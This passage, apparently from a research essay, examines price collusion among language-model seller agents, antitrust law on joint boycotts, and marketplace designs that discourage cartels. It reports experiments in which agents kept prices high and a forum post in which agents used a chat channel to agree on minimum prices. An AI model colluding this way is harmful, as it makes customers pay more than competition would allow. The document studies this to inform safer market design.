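The last two columns apply the study's demand formula to each number of sellers, assuming that its other settings stayed the same. Keppo and colleagues compared every price with the two-seller figure of $1.47, which gives markups of 36%, 11% and 3% for three, four and five sellers. This comparison overstates how far competition was restored. Five sellers failed to settle on a common price, but their customers still paid more than they would have in a competitive market with five sellers.

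The experiment doesn't show that anyone enforced these prices. Two sellers told to ignore the future also settled on a price after 159 rounds, and it was the competitive price, so settling is not itself a sign of collusion. The three-seller price of $2.00 is exactly what a monopolist would charge in that market, but it is also a round number, twice the cost, and the price that Tran and Yu's models set with or without enforcement.

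Some differences between sellers also reduced prices. When only one of the two sellers took the future into account, the markup fell from 22% to 10%. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program reduced it to between 2% and 8%, and prices never settled. But pairing a larger model with a smaller one left it at 21%, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Agents from different companies may therefore collude as easily as copies of one model if they have similar aims and can understand each other's prices.

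### What sellers can see

A cartel has to notice cheating before it can punish it. Let D be the profit from undercutting, C the profit from keeping to the cartel price and N the profit under competition, and suppose the other seller notices a cut with probability ρ. Keppo and colleagues show that keeping the price up is worthwhile if

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − C + ρ(C − N)).

With the profits in the first table, the minimum δ is 0.39 if sellers notice every cut, 0.56 if they notice half and 0.72 if they notice a quarter. In the experiment, the markup fell from 22% to 7% when only one of the two sellers could see the other's past prices.

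*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in a harsher market, where the cheapest seller gets every customer and competition should push prices down almost to cost. Agents that set a price every round after reading the full history, including the competitor's prices, still kept prices high when competing against copies of themselves. Prices fell to near the competitive level when agents instead read only a summary of how their own prices had performed and updated their pricing plan every 25 rounds.

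To see which difference mattered, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Hiding the competitor's prices and replacing the full history with a summary reduced prices the most. Asking for a set of probabilities instead of a single price made little difference. With full histories and visible prices, 96% to 99% of the agents' written reasoning concerned the competitor, compared with 3% to 6% when they had summaries and couldn't see the competitor's prices. Individual runs varied widely and there were only five per version, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

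Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" for these results, and they didn't force any seller to cheat, so the high prices may not have depended on punishment. Still, hiding sellers' prices from one another seems to help customers whether the high prices come from a cartel or a shared habit.

### Sellers that can talk

Agents that can send messages can share their plans directly instead of inferring them from prices. The forum post *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes a simulated auction in which sellers could use an optional chat channel. Their instructions were to maximise total profit and did not mention collusion. Models from every major developer used the channel to agree on minimum prices. One seller wrote to another, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle", and added that nobody should undercut. This is explicit collusion, and if people had sent the message,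 it would be strong evidence against them.

Agents can also agree to collude without enforcing the agreement. When Tran and Yu let traders running on Qwen3-8B send one message per round, 79% to 84% of the messages proposed acting together. None contained a threat, and no trader responded when another broke the agreement. Such a cartel would last only until its members noticed that cheating went unpunished.

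Banning messages is not enough, because agents can settle on high prices without them. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also found this in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, and they report that warnings against collusion often failed when nothing in the market enforced them. Keppo and colleagues had more success with such instructions on GPT-5-mini, while in the *Institutional AI* experiment a written ban had mixed effects and penalties worked better. An operator that profits from high prices has little reason to include such a warning.

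### When a joint refusal to deal is illegal

A cartel can punish an undercutter by boycotting it or anyone who does business with it. Antitrust courts are therefore suspicious of competitors who jointly refuse to deal with someone, even when their target is a real cheat. US courts condemn some agreements "per se", without considering any justification. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

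Richman traces how the Supreme Court has applied these tests to boycotts. In 1914 it ruled against an association of lumber retailers that circulated the names of wholesalers who also sold directly to consumers. The members had agreed to little more than sharing information, but the Court held that the list's only possible purpose was a boycott. In 1941 it ruled against the Fashion Originators' Guild, whose members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Court would not consider whether the boycott was reasonable, and said it would be illegal even if copying designs were against the law. The precedent is awkward for any group that boycotts cheats, because the guild was also punishing people it saw as wrongdoers.

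Other rulings are more favourable. In 1925 the Court allowed cement makers to share information about customers' contracts to prevent fraud. In 1985 it declined to condemn a buying cooperative automatically for expelling a member, because no one had shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something its competitors needed. A 1998 decision confirmed that automatic condemnation applies only to boycotts in which direct competitors agree among themselves. Lower courts have let competitors exchange customers' credit histories as long as each decides for itself whether to refuse credit.

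It can be hard to establish whether refusals to deal amount to an agreement. Courts may infer one if the firms' conduct would make sense only if each expected the others to join in. Richman thinks this describes diamond dealers, who turn down profitable deals with anyone the club has expelled. Greif's model of the Maghribi traders suggests a defence, because its merchants refuse to deal with a known cheat out of self-interest and need no promise from anyone. But their reasons depend on expecting others to refuse as well, so a court could find an agreement or reject one on the same facts.

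Richman argues that antitrust law should accept a "court failure" defence. It would let competitors jointly boycott a cheat if public courts can't enforce their contracts and a boycott can enforce them at a lower cost than the alternatives. For diamonds, the main alternative is a single large firm that employs and supervises the dealers. Such a firm can prevent theft, but its employees have less reason than independent dealers to search for the right buyer for each stone. As of 2009, the Supreme Court had not recognised such a defence.

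Trades of a few cents between agents seem a strong example of deals that courts fail to enforce. But escrow or a deposit can protect some of these deals without excluding anyone, and a court that accepted Richman's approach would have to compare a boycott with those alternatives.

He thinks such boycotts can do harm, because the ability to exclude traders can also protect insiders from competition. He cites Greif's finding that the German Hansa, a medieval association of merchants, began by helping to enforce contracts and gradually became a monopoly. New York's diamond dealers also used their club for purposes unrelated to cheating. After the Second World War, when most members were refugees or relatives of victims, the club resolved to post the names of any who dealt in German goods. The Justice Department sued in 1952, and the club did not contest the charge.

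### A blacklist that keeps out a cheaper seller

Suppose ten firms sell most of the eight-cent analyses. Their agents share a blacklist of sellers whose work has failed an automatic check, and the marketplace blocks payments to anyone on it. A new seller has found a cheaper method and charges five cents. Two in a hundred of its files contain invented numbers, compared with one in a hundred from the established firms. After a few complaints, it goes on the blacklist.

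This is a hard case because the complaints are true and the newcomer is less reliable. But whether buyers are better off without it depends on how much a bad file costs them. If a bad file costs H cents, buying from the newcomer costs 5 + 0.02H cents on average and buying from an established firm costs 8 + 0.01H, so the newcomer is the better choice if H is below 300. A buyer using the analysis for a rough forecast should probably choose the newcomer, while one about to charter a ship should not. The blacklist rules out the newcomer for both, and at 10,000 jobs a day it keeps the price of a day's work $300 higher.

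The 1914 lumber case is strong precedent against the firms, since they are competitors circulating a list that shuts out a seller with a different way of doing business. They could cite the cement case to argue that they were only preventing fraud, but the cement makers used their information to cancel individual contracts, while this list cuts the newcomer off from all its customers. The ten firms also have market power, and the automatic block removes the independent decision that protects firms when they exchange credit histories. The outcome might then depend on whether they list one another for the same failures. If an established firm with a failure rate of two in a hundred stays off the list, the rule looks like an excuse to exclude the newcomer.

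In a close parallel to the newcomer's case, the Diamond Dealers Club expelled Martin Rapaport over his price list, relying on a rule against conduct that reflected badly on members' integrity. Richman thinks the justification for boycotting cheats doesn't extend to boycotting an innovator. The newcomer is both an innovator and somewhat less reliable, so the two kinds of boycott overlap in its case.

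A less restrictive list would give each seller's failure rate and leave the choice to buyers. Buyers with much to lose would avoid the newcomer, and others could buy from it and save three cents. The marketplace could reserve automatic blocks for sellers that take the money and deliver nothing. Competitors could still file false complaints, much as groups of reviewers can inflate ratings, so someone other than the ten firms should check the complaints.

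### Designs that favour honest trade

The most promising difference between the two uses of enforcement is the information they require. A buyer avoiding cheats needs to know whether a seller delivered what it promised, while a cartel punishing undercutters needs to know what its members charged. A marketplace could therefore publish delivery records but not the price of each sale. The pricing experiments support this, since prices were lower when agents couldn't see what their competitors charged.

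Payments through x402 make such a separation harder, because they appear on public blockchains. If each seller uses a known wallet and charges a fixed price per job, competitors can read its prices from the payments it receives. Hiding prices also makes it harder for buyers to compare them. A marketplace could quote prices only to buyers who ask, but a seller could pose as a buyer to get them. No experiment has tested whether agents can still hold a cartel together when they have to collect prices this way.

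The results with four and five sellers suggest that open entry makes collusion harder, but extra sellers add no competition if one operator owns them all. Requirements that deter returning cheats, such as deposits and a period of poor treatment for newcomers, also protect established sellers from competition. Making these requirements no larger than a cheat's likely gain would limit the harm. The experiments by Keppo and colleagues fixed the number of sellers at the start, so they don't show how an existing cartel would respond to a new competitor.

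Whether customers belong to the community that makes and applies the rules may matter most. Customers want penalties for sellers who fail to deliver, but they have no reason to punish a seller for charging less. If sellers alone write the rules, they can call low prices unfair and put a seller who charges them on the same list as real cheats. Requiring every entry to name the customer and the broken promise would expose such listings, because a seller who has only cut prices hasn't cheated any customer.

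Customers also need a say in judging disputes. In 2006 a Texas jeweller, Brett Stettner, sued a New York dealer who was holding his diamond, worth at least $1.5 million. The dealer wanted the club's arbitrators to hear the case, and the club's chairman, who had his own disagreement with Stettner, testified on the dealer's side. The court kept the case and ordered the dealer to return the diamond. A buyer of eight-cent analyses could not turn to a court as Stettner did, so a judge chosen only by sellers would be more dangerous for that buyer.

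Giving buyers control would still leave a risk of collusion, since large buyers can also work together, for instance by threatening to blacklist any seller that raises its price. A mixed panel might restrain both sides, but researchers have not yet compared lists run by sellers, by buyers and by both. An experiment comparing them would need both a seller that cheats and a newcomer that charges lower prices, to test whether the agents exclude the cheat and keep buying from the newcomer.
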